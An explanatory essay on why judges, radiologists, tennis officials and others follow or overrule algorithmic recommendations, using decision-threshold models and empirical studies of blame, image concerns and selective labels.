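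Suppose the machine recommends detention. If the judge detains, her result equals the reference point, so she feels neither a gain nor a loss. If she releases and the outcome is good, she has avoided a false alarm and gains $c_F$. If she releases and the outcome is bad, she suffers a miss that detention would have prevented, which she feels as $\lambda c_M$. She therefore detains when $p\,\lambda c_M > (1-p)\,c_F$, which puts her threshold at $c_F/(c_F+\lambda c_M)$. This is the earlier formula for $p_{\text{safe}}$ with

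$$\Delta_M = (\lambda-1)\,c_M,$$

and the same steps after a recommendation to release give $\Delta_F = (\lambda-1)\,c_F$.

With costs of 1 and 4, a $\lambda$ of 2.25 gives the $\Delta_M$ of 5 used above and a $\Delta_F$ of 1.25, so the judge's thresholds are 0.10 and 0.36. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that the extra cost is larger for the error that already had the higher cost, and they take this as a reason to concentrate on $\Delta_M$. But loss aversion raises the evidence needed to overrule either recommendation by the same factor, $\lambda$. In the bail example, the judge needs evidence of 9 to 1 in both cases, where the principal would need 4 to 1. She overrules 2 per cent of recommendations to detain and fewer than 1 per cent of recommendations to release, and the principal's loss is 310.

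Loss aversion should therefore make people reluctant to overrule the machine in either direction, while fear of lawsuits or headlines should do so mainly when the machine has advised caution. The derivation from loss aversion assumes that people use the recommendation as their reference point, but a judge with twenty years on the bench might measure her results against her own usual practice instead.

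### Blaming the radiologist

Mock-jury experiments provide the most direct evidence that people punish a mistake more heavily when a machine had advised otherwise. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, led one published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the study presented more than 1,300 participants with hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

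Participants saw the radiologist as more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. Bernstein told Brown University that missing something an AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had agreed with the radiologist's reading than when it had disagreed. This is close to the comparison needed for the model, because the doctor's error is the same and only the machine's advice differs.

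Participants were also more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Someone who hears only that the software flagged the scan may assume it is rarely wrong and so see the doctor's disagreement as reckless. If that explanation is correct, part of $\Delta_M$ comes from outsiders overestimating the machine's accuracy, and a doctor who knows the real error rate still has to worry about being judged by people who don't know it.

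The team's follow-up experiment kept the radiologist's mistake the same but varied how the radiologist had worked. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the AI flagged the patient's CT scan as abnormal, the radiologist judged it normal, and the missed bleed caused irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI's result and again with it.

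When the radiologist had read the scan once, 75 per cent of the mock jurors found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53 per cent after two readings. The final decision and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions. If a finding of fault costs a radiologist a fixed amount, the second reading cuts the expected penalty for this miss by nearly 30 per cent. The cost of overruling the machine therefore depends partly on whether the doctor can show that the disagreement came from reading the scan independently.

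These experiments are weaker evidence about $\Delta_M$ than the percentages might suggest. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, notes that the follow-up can't predict real-world outcomes and that nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. Every scenario also begins after the patient has sued, whereas real radiologists must weigh how likely a lawsuit is. Because every case involved a miss, the results don't show whether anyone would blame a doctor for ordering a needless test against the AI's advice, which is what $\Delta_F$ represents. The experiments measured how observers assign blame but didn't test whether doctors change their decisions in response.

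### The cost of agreeing with the machine

Some people have the opposite worry, that following the software will make them look lazy or unsure. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this in a field experiment on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, where he hired 450 workers in the United States to categorize images. They first gave their own answer, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Each received $10, and 30 per cent would be invited back at double the pay, based on ratings by a human resources specialist.

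For some workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was hidden switched in 30.5 per cent of cases, compared with 26.2 per cent for those whose switching was visible. Visibility also lowered accuracy from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent, because these workers gave up some of the AI's correct answers. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not become better at choosing when to switch.

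This happened even though the workers knew that the specialist had been told to rate them on how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task. Telling another group that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform did not help either. To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose a trait to highlight in public feedback on their profile. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also disclose whether they used AI more or less than average.

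Their fear had some basis. Returning workers rated one another, and their own pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with. They penalized three additional switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

Money and careers aren't necessary for the effect. In an earlier online experiment, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) paid 220 people for accuracy alone in a similar task with 50 blurred images. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus. Half knew the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. Nothing depended on the comparison, yet this group used the AI 4.5 percentage points less, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. They were also 55 per cent more likely to say the coming call made them uncomfortable.

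In the bail model, a cost of agreement moves both thresholds the opposite way from a deviation cost. If following the machine carried a cost of 0.25 for a judge each time, whatever the outcome, her threshold would be 0.25 after a recommendation to detain and 0.15 after a recommendation to release. The experiments should be applied to judges with care, because participants in both were seen abandoning an answer they had already given, and a judge who forms her first opinion after reading the recommendation never has to do that in public. The tasks also had no safe or risky option, so they can't show whether image concerns affect the two kinds of override equally.

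Almog points out that studies of hiring, radiology and bail mostly find professionals using recommendations too little. A model that predicts too much adherence could still be right, because overconfidence or image concerns could outweigh a real deviation cost. Managers may be able to influence which effect is stronger. Grimon and Mills did find gains from an algorithmic tool in child protection, where managers had encouraged workers to consult it in team meetings. Almog suggests that this may have reduced the stigma of using it.

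### Being right alone and being wrong alone

*Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models both a penalty for being wrong alone and a reward for being right alone. A decision maker and an AI each receive a signal about which of two states is true, the AI announces its signal, and the decision maker gives the final answer. His payoff is 1 if both are right and −1 if both are wrong. If only he is right, his payoff is $U_1$, which is at least 1 because he has shown himself better than the machine. If only he is wrong, it is $U_4$, which is at most −1 because he can't share the blame. The gap between $U_4$ and −1 works like a deviation cost, and any excess of $U_1$ over 1 is a reward for independence.

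What matters for his choice is the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{U_1+1}{1-U_4}.$$

He contradicts the AI when the odds that it is wrong are greater than $1/\gamma$. Someone who cares only about accuracy has a $\gamma$ of 1 and contradicts the AI when it is more likely wrong than right. If being wrong alone brings a penalty of 3 and being right alone brings no bonus, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and he needs odds of 2 to 1. If being right alone also brought a bonus of 3, his wish to stand out would cancel his fear of blame, so $\gamma$ would return to 1 and his decisions would look unbiased.

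When the two forces don't cancel, a better AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose one state has a prior probability of 60 per cent, the decision maker's signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the AI is right slightly less than 75 per cent of the time, he uses both signals and gives the less likely answer only when both point to it. He is then right 81 per cent of the time. Once the AI's accuracy passes 75 per cent, contradicting it is no longer worth the risk of being wrong alone, so he always follows it, and his accuracy drops to the AI's 75 per cent. Lagziel and Tsodikovich call this switching point the *dependency threshold*. A decision maker with a $\gamma$ of 1 would follow the AI blindly only once it was right about 86 per cent of the time, and his accuracy would not drop at that point.

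The wish to stand out can instead lead a decision maker to ignore the AI altogether. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the AI is 80 per cent accurate, this happens once his own accuracy rises past 75 per cent, and the accuracy of the final answer again falls from 81 to 75 per cent.

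## Do people's thresholds move in practice when error costs change?

These models are hard to test outside the laboratory because whatever changes a person's error costs usually also changes what the person knows. For example, a court that introduces risk-assessment software gives its judges both a new prediction and something to blame if a release goes wrong. The most useful studies come from the rare cases in which only the costs changed, or in which a researcher was able to separate the two effects.

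### A recommendation that contained no news

Kentucky introduced the prediction first and the recommendation later. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state scored defendants with the same checklist, which gave up to 24 points for things like missed court dates and pending cases. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the score. The judge then set bail in a few minutes.

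On 8 June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to set no money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants, and none for high-risk defendants. Judges who disagreed had to give the officer a reason, but a phrase like "flight risk" was enough.

A judge who already knows a defendant's risk level learns nothing more about the defendant from a recommendation that follows automatically from that level. Albright therefore reasons that if recommendations work only by informing judges, the new law should not have changed their decisions. If recommendations also reduce the blame judges face for a release that goes wrong, judges should have become more lenient, but only with low- and moderate-risk defendants.

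That is roughly what happened in about 131,000 initial bail decisions. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to the high-risk group. The comparison matters because a general shift towards leniency, due to full jails for example, should have affected high-risk defendants too.

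Albright also compares defendants on either side of the cutoff, who are almost equally risky. After the law, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. The recommendation doesn't explain the whole gap, because defendants with 14 points are also labelled "high risk" and are more likely to have an old felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation, an increase of about 40 per cent on a base of 16 per cent.

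The main threat to this result is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some may have become more lenient simply because they now heard it. To estimate how often judges already used the risk level, Albright looks at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label "low" made judges more lenient by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If all judges react to the label in the same way, they were already using it in about 80 per cent of cases before the law. After adjusting for the other 20 per cent, the estimated effect at the high-risk cutoff is 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent.

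She then looks at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Any judge could see they were low risk, so the label should hardly have mattered. Judges had already set no money bail for 66 per cent of them, but that share still rose by about 15 points.

### Why read this as cover?

In Albright's model, a judge's only costs are to her reputation. A rearrest after a lenient decision looks like a mistake and damages her reputation badly. Detaining someone also damages it somewhat, because nobody can confirm that the detention was necessary. If the legislature recommended leniency, the judge can pass on part of the blame for a rearrest. Albright notes that judges in New York have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail committed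 a lethal crime, and part of the criticism was that the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment.

Suppose a recommendation to release takes away 5 of the 9 that a miss would cost the bail judge with costs of 1 and 9. Her threshold after that recommendation rises from 0.10 to the principal's 0.20. Here, following the recommendation reduces her cost of a miss, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess add a cost for going against it. An observer can't tell the two apart from her decisions alone, because the deviation cost of 1.25 in the earlier example also moves her threshold to 0.20.

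Other explanations also fit. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have become more lenient because they thought legislators wanted them to, whether or not anyone would blame them. Having to give a reason also made overrides slightly more work, although saying two words on the phone seems unlikely to explain a change of 15 percentage points. Nobody measured how much blame judges expected before or after the law.

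Albright's wording has become more cautious. In a March 2024 draft, Albright put the effect for marginal cases at 50 per cent and attributed it to "reputational cover". In the abstract that the Minneapolis Fed now publishes, Albright gives 30 to 40 per cent and says only that the results are consistent with recommendations changing the cost of certain decisions.

The study has two further weaknesses. The period before the law lasts less than three months, so the estimate of the earlier gap at the cutoff is imprecise. The law was also about 150 pages long and required police to issue citations instead of arresting people for many minor offences, so Albright had to drop those offences to keep the two groups of defendants comparable.

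Whatever the mechanism, judges moved only part of the way towards what the law recommended. They had been granting leniency to 32 per cent of defendants, and the law recommended it for about 90 per cent of all defendants. Even after becoming more lenient, judges set money bail for roughly half of the people for whom the law recommended none.

Albright cites two similar results. In a 2024 paper, David Hausman reports that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its software, but the agency changed the predictions at the same time. An older study looked at cases where someone had made an arithmetic mistake in calculating the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. Judges' actual sentences moved with the mistake, even though the facts of the case were the same.

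### Judges before an election

An election makes a visible mistake more damaging for a judge but provides no new information about the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little.

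Fear of blame explains both the rise and the fall. If the judges had learned that the software was better than they had thought, they would have had no reason to stop following it after the election. But the election could have raised the cost of every miss ($k_M$) or only of a miss against the software's advice ($\Delta_M$), and only the judges' responses to release recommendations would distinguish the two. Another possible explanation is that judges who are busy campaigning have less time for each file and follow the software to save effort.

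### Line calls under review

In tennis, the human decides first. A line judge calls a ball "in" or "out" without seeing the machine's output, and the machine may then correct the call. The judge has no recommendation to overrule, so tennis provides evidence about thresholds but not about overrides. Its big advantage over bail is that cameras record where every ball landed, including the balls that nobody disputed.

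The Hawk-Eye camera system reconstructs where a ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm, according to its makers. In March 2006, professional tennis tournaments began letting players challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye settle it on a large screen in front of the crowd. Some tournaments had already been running the cameras before then, so *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) could compare officials' first calls with and without the threat of review. The researchers inferred those calls from the course of each point and the records of challenges, and checked their method against video.

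The data cover 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them played before review was introduced. Only about 3,300 of the roughly 474,000 bounces were within 20 mm (less than a third of a ball's width) of a line.

Hawk-Eye review made wrongly calling a ball "out" worse for officials than wrongly calling it "in". If an official calls a ball "in" and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the reversal usually settles the point. If the official calls it "out" and it was in, the call has already stopped the rally. The chair umpire must then judge whether the call hindered play and either award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that judgment too. An official who wants to avoid these disputes therefore has reason to call more close balls "in".

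Officials shifted towards calling balls in. Among balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. Among balls landing up to 20 mm inside it, mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Neither change alone meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052 and 0.256). Almog and colleagues find stronger evidence when they compare the change in the error rate just outside the line with the average change in the first 40 mm inside it. The difference is 14.5 points (p = 0.034).

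Officials shifted towards calling balls "in", even though review corrected 34 per cent of mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line and only 22 per cent of mistaken "out" calls. An official who hated both kinds of public correction equally would have leaned towards "out". If reversals were the only new cost, and officials expected those rates, a reversed "out" call must have felt more than one and a half times as bad as a reversed "in" call to move them towards "in".

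Officials also called more of the later close balls in a match "in" after Hawk-Eye had overturned a mistaken "out" call, and fewer after it had overturned a mistaken "in" call. The reaction to each additional overturned "out" call was 8.9 points larger than the reaction to each additional overturned "in" call. Almog and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because players choose which calls to challenge.

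It is unclear whether officials became more accurate overall. On balls within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, with a standard error of 0.8. Most of the improvement came from balls other than serves. On serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

The biggest weakness is that tournaments did not adopt review at random. Nearly all the matches without review were played earlier, and more of them were at top-tier events. The records also don't identify the officials, although a leading official of the period told Almog and colleagues that the pool of umpires had stayed much the same and that nobody had instructed them to make more "in" calls. When the comparison is limited to tournaments that had matches both with and without review, the difference shrinks from 14.5 points to 10.2 and its p-value rises to 0.152.

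### What is review worth if people respond to it?

If officials change their calls once Hawk-Eye can overrule them, a tournament can't reliably judge whether the system is worth its price by taking the mistakes officials made before review and subtracting the share that review would correct. Almog and colleagues show how far off that estimate can be. The table gives their figures for every 100 calls within 100 mm of a line.

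| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| Left after review if first calls had stayed the same | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |
| Left after review with the calls officials actually made | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

If officials had kept making the same first calls, review would have removed 3.68 mistakes per 100 close calls. With the calls they actually made, the reduction was 4.86. Review is therefore worth about 32 per cent more than a calculation that ignores the officials' response would suggest, assuming that every remaining mistake costs the tournament the same and a corrected one costs nothing. Almog and colleagues put the price of the system at 50,000 dollars per court for a week with 625 close calls. At that price, review would break even if each remaining mistake cost the tournament 2,174 dollars when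 the officials' response is ignored, but only 1,645 dollars when it is included.

The answer changes if a mistaken "in" call is much worse than a mistaken "out" call. Compared with the simple prediction, the officials' response leaves 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls. Once a mistaken "in" call costs more than about four times as much as a mistaken "out" call, the extra "in" mistakes outweigh the avoided "out" mistakes, and the simple calculation makes review look better than it is. If a mistaken "in" call costs ten times as much, a mistaken "out" call has to cost 435 dollars for review to pay for itself, rather than the 386 dollars given by the simple calculation.

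In the bail example, the ratio of the principal's costs is four to one, though such a ratio may be unlikely in tennis. If judges shifted their mistakes as the tennis officials did, towards the kind that is four times as costly to the court, the court would gain almost nothing, even though the judges made fewer mistakes overall.

Correcting a call can also do harm, since replaying the point doesn't restore the rally that the call interrupted. If correcting a mistake is as harmful as leaving it, review has no value in the simple calculation, and any benefit must come from officials making fewer mistakes.

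The 32 per cent figure is fragile, though. It uses raw error rates, and much of it comes from a 1.4-point fall in first-call mistakes that is no longer statistically significant once Almog and colleagues control for the type of shot and match. If officials would have improved anyway, the simple calculation was closer to the truth. This problem affects the reversal at high cost ratios less, because the reversal depends only on the increase in mistaken "in" calls, for which the evidence is better.

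### Baseball's new strike zone

Major League Baseball introduced its own challenge system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through an imaginary box called the strike zone, and a ball if it didn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge the call immediately, and a camera system decides. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

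Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to August 2026 and 8,447 challenges, 54 per cent of which succeeded. For each season they estimated where umpires switched from calling strikes to calling balls, and how sharply they switched. These measures closely resemble the response criterion and sensitivity. Both had been changing for years, so the researchers compared 2026 with a forecast from the previous eleven seasons.

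The boundary moved inwards by more than forecast, meaning that umpires became stricter about what counts as a strike. Its sharpness stayed on trend, so they were no better at telling close pitches apart than they would have been anyway. Among fastballs near the edge of the zone, the share of pitches outside the zone that umpires wrongly called strikes fell from 42 per cent in earlier years to 25 per cent in 2026. The share of pitches inside the zone that they wrongly called balls stayed at about 15 per cent. For changeups, which are slower, the share wrongly called balls rose from 13 to 18 per cent, as should happen under a stricter criterion.

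It is harder to say that review caused any of this, because the league changed the official definition of the strike zone in the same season and umpires may just have been applying the new one. Lee and colleagues adjust for the new definition statistically, but both changes affected every umpire at once, so there is no unaffected comparison group. They describe the result as a departure from the earlier pattern, not a causal effect.

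Another of their findings fits the idea that review makes some mistakes more costly. Before 2026, umpires tended to give batters with several All-Star selections a smaller strike zone, which helps the batter. In 2026, the differences between established stars and other batters narrowed. A favour to a famous player is more embarrassing when the pitcher can have it reversed on a screen. (The new definition could have contributed here too, by giving everyone a more exact standard.)

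A better test would compare pitches from the same game, when the definition is fixed but the risk of a challenge differs between wrongly called balls and wrongly called strikes. This happens, for example, when the batting team has used up its challenges and the fielding team hasn't, so only a wrongly called ball can lead to a public reversal. Almog and colleagues report that *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 paper by Constantine Michopoulos and others, finds that unequal pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within games.

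### Orders that ignore the work of stacking shelves

Error costs can also differ because a system's designers left something out. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), Karel van Donselaar and colleagues described five stores of a supermarket chain where software proposed orders and managers regularly moved them from busy days to quieter ones. The software didn't account for the labour of handling deliveries in the store. The managers had to find that labour, so a large delivery on a busy day was worse for them than the software's calculations reflected.

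This is weaker evidence of a moving threshold than the bail study, because nobody changed the managers' costs to see the effect. The researchers inferred the motive from which products the managers moved. Still, it shows that a cost missing from the software's objective can lead to predictable overrides, and that the cost need not be selfish. The chain pays for the shelf-stacking too, so in this respect the managers' costs may have been closer to the principal's than the software's were.

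### Attention, beliefs and learning

In Kentucky, before elections, and on the tennis court, people's decisions moved in the direction that the change in error costs predicts. It would be hard to explain all three results without some role for costs, though each result alone has other possible explanations.

Greater attention is the easiest alternative explanation to check, since a more attentive person should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. On the closest tennis balls, one kind of mistake rose as the other fell, and baseball umpires' judgement did not improve beyond the trend. Attention may still explain part of the tennis results. For balls landing between 20 and 100 mm from the line, officials' mistake rate was about 2 percentage points lower under review, on both serves and other shots, and these calls are easy enough for care to help.

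Changed beliefs are harder to rule out as an explanation, because the override threshold depends on the prior risk as well as the error costs. In baseball, for example, umpires call the widest strike zone when the batter has three balls and no strikes, and the tightest when he has no balls and two strikes. They might dislike making the call that ends the batter's turn, which would be a cost. But a pitcher who has already thrown three balls is also likely to aim for the zone, so an umpire who is unsure where the pitch went has good reason to guess "strike". The best answer to this objection is the Kentucky evidence on obviously low-risk defendants, because the law could hardly have taught judges anything about them. In tennis, balls landed at much the same distances from the line before and after review was introduced, which suggests that the umpires' prior had little reason to change.

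However, tennis officials may have changed their beliefs about their own eyesight. Before review, they made clearly more mistaken "out" calls than mistaken "in" calls, a bias that research on how people see moving objects could explain. Under review, the two rates were almost equal, at 6.27 and 6.19 per 100 close calls. Officials who had simply learned from the replays that they called too many balls out would also have made the two mistakes about equally often, even with no fear of an argument about the point. The shift towards "in" calls also seems to have built up over months, as learning would. But learning should have reduced mistakes on the closest serves, and they increased.

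Lasting learning explains the other cases less well. The judges went back to their old habits after the election. Baseball umpires who had wrongly called a strike a ball moved the boundary outwards for the rest of that game, but Lee and colleagues could no longer detect the change at the start of the umpire's next one. (Their estimates are too imprecise to exclude a small effect that lasted.)

These studies use the direction in which decisions moved to infer that error costs changed. None measures the costs themselves. To calculate the size of the change, a researcher would also need to know the probability that the judge or umpire had in mind in each case. A rise of 15 points in lenient bail could come from a small change in cost if many defendants were close to the judges' threshold, or from a large one if few were.

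## How can one tell a biased override from an informed one?

The Kentucky judges and the tennis officials changed their decisions as a group. An organisation assessing one judge or police officer has less evidence. Often it knows only how frequently that person disagrees with the software, and several very different explanations could account for that rate.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Her protection depends on the score and ranges from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Officers can raise the score if they see more danger, but according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, they leave it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas, which audits algorithms, concludes that the system in effect makes the decision. The figure is rather weak, since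 AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had only limited data.

Even if the 95 per cent figure were reliable, it wouldn't show that officers follow the system blindly. In the bail example, someone with the principal's costs, correct beliefs and modest private information agrees with the machine in 94 per cent of cases. If she could overrule it only towards caution, as officers reportedly can in VioGén, she would agree in 97 per cent. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to keep it, and the records count that as agreement. But someone who never read a file and raised one score in twenty at random would also reach 95 per cent.

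### Four judges with the same override rate

Frequent overrides are no easier to interpret. Each judge in the next table overrules about 12 per cent of all recommendations. The prior risk and the machine are the same as in the earlier bail example, and every judge has a sensitivity of 1 except the well-informed one, whose sensitivity is 1.5.

| Decision maker | Share of "detain" overruled | Share of "release" overruled | Principal's loss per 1,000 |
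|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's costs, well informed | 24% | 7% | 242 |
| Costs of 1 and 9 | 2% | 16% | 330 |
| Principal's costs, thinks the prior risk is 36 per cent | 2% | 16% | 330 |
| Principal's costs, gives the machine too little weight | 20% | 9% | 309 |

If everyone followed the machine, the loss would be 320. The same override rate can therefore accompany decisions that are much better than the machine's or decisions that are worse.

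Counting the overrides of each recommendation separately helps a little, because it distinguishes the judge with unusual error costs from the well-informed one. It doesn't distinguish the judge with unusual costs from the judge who overestimates the prior risk. These two make the same decision in every case, so no record of their decisions, however long, could separate them. The override rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the error costs. A prior risk of 36 per cent means odds of 9 to 16, which is 2.25 times the true odds of 1 to 4. Overestimating the odds by that factor therefore has the same effect as caring 2.25 times as much about misses.

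A well-informed judge and one who distrusts the algorithm override it at similar rates. But their decisions lead to different outcomes, so an organisation that knew those outcomes could tell the two judges apart.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Courts never find out what a detained defendant, such as the man jailed in Fayette County, would have done if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which cases get an outcome, or label. Here is what the judge with error costs of 1 and 9 does with 1,000 defendants.

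| Her decision | Would have done well | Would have had a bad outcome | What the court learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 557 | 22 | Both numbers |
| Detain | 243 | 178 | Only the total of 421 |

The record includes the judge's 22 misses but not her 243 false alarms, which make up most of the principal's loss. Of the defendants she releases, 3.8 per cent have a bad outcome. A judge who had the same information but weighed errors as the principal does would release more people, and 5.4 per cent of those released would have a bad outcome. The overcautious judge's record therefore looks better, even though her decisions lead to a greater loss for the principal.

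In medicine, the hidden mistakes are often missed diagnoses. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, gives the example of emergency doctors who decide which patients to test for a heart attack. The hospital learns how many of the tested patients had one, but not how many of the untested patients did.

Later scans sometimes provide the missing outcome. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54 per cent of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no clot.

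A doctor can have good reason for every override even if most of them turn out to be wrong. The 54 per cent figure may overstate the radiologists' errors, because treatment may have cleared some of the clots by then. But even if all 54 per cent were wrong, the diagnoses would still have been right 46 per cent of the time, more than twice the 20 per cent that someone with the principal's costs would require.

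Overrides can also be biased even when their average outcome looks good. If the judge with costs of 1 and 9 had a sensitivity of 2, about a third of the people she detained against a recommendation to release would have had a bad outcome. That is well above the principal's threshold of 0.20, but she would also be detaining people with a risk of 0.11. Her threshold shows only in the close cases, and an average mixes these with the clear ones.

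### Comparing a judge with the software at her own release rate

Angelova and colleagues found a way to measure judges' skill separately from their error costs. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city whose risk report opens this account of bail. The judges overruled 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

For each judge, the researchers compared the defendants she released with those the software would have released if it had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores. They counted how many in each group missed a court date or were arrested again. A judge who ranks defendants as the software does gets the same result as the software, however many she wants to release, so she does better or worse only if she ranks them differently.

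The software would have released some people whom the judges detained, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. The court's rota helps with estimating this because a defendant's judge depends on who is on shift, so judges working at comparable times see much the same mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone with a score below a given cutoff, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to the rate for everyone below that cutoff. The researchers fitted a line to all the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent, which gave a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent for the full set of defendants.

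The judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, higher than the software would have achieved at the same release rates. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the software, and 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The standard errors are 6 and 14 percentage points respectively, so the second figure is quite uncertain. Among the people the judges released, the misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent, which is higher than it would have been if they had released everybody.

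The other 10 per cent of judges beat the software, but they are hard to identify in advance. They didn't overrule it significantly more or less often than their colleagues, and experience, gender, race, party and legal training didn't predict who they were. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the judges the researchers classed as more skilled. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases did predict performance in the second half, which suggests the differences between judges weren't just luck.

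Skilled and less skilled judges seem to differ in how they use facts that the software ignores. In this city, judges usually decide from the written report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from pretrial officers, which predict a lot. In a survey, the less skilled judges also rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the skilled judges did. The skilled judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

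One objection is that the judges may have been trying to prevent something other than misconduct in general. A judge who worries only about violence might look unskilled because she pays little attention to missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and again with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar. In the weighted version, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the software.

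The method can also fail because it assumes each judge has a single threshold. The judge with a cost of agreement has two, 0.25 after a recommendation to detain and 0.15 after a recommendation to release. She would release a defendant with a risk of 0.24 in the first case and detain one with a risk of 0.16 in the second. She would therefore appear to estimate risk poorly even if both her estimates were perfect.

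The method also can't show whether a judge's overrides are good for the principal, because by design it doesn't account for how many people she detains. In the bail example, 3.8 per cent of the defendants released by the judge with costs of 1 and 9 have a bad outcome. If the machine released the same number from those it recommends for release, the figure would be 5.9 per cent if it picked them at random and about 4.1 per cent if it used a finely graded score. The judge would therefore count among the successful 10 per cent, although the principal would lose less if she followed the machine.

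### Managers, doctors and a broken tool

Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li of managers who could overrule a job test when hiring. Managers who did so more often ended up with worse hires. If they had made more exceptions because they had more private information, their hires should have been better. But the finding doesn't show whether the managers misjudged applicants or wanted something else from them. For example, a manager who needs to fill a shift by Monday may knowingly hire someone who won't stay long.

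Experts' choices for themselves can help distinguish biased overrides from informed ones, because the experts bear the consequences. A 2022 paper by Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. A doctor choosing her own medicine has no lawsuit to fear and no hospital whose costs differ from hers, so different error costs probably don't explain the result. Expertise is a plausible explanation, though doctors may also overestimate how much they know.

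Another approach is to see what people do when the algorithm is wrong. In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its child-welfare screeners a tool that scored each report of maltreatment from 1 to 20. It later turned out that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so screeners had seen some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova) compared the scores shown with the correct ones in 10,946 reports.

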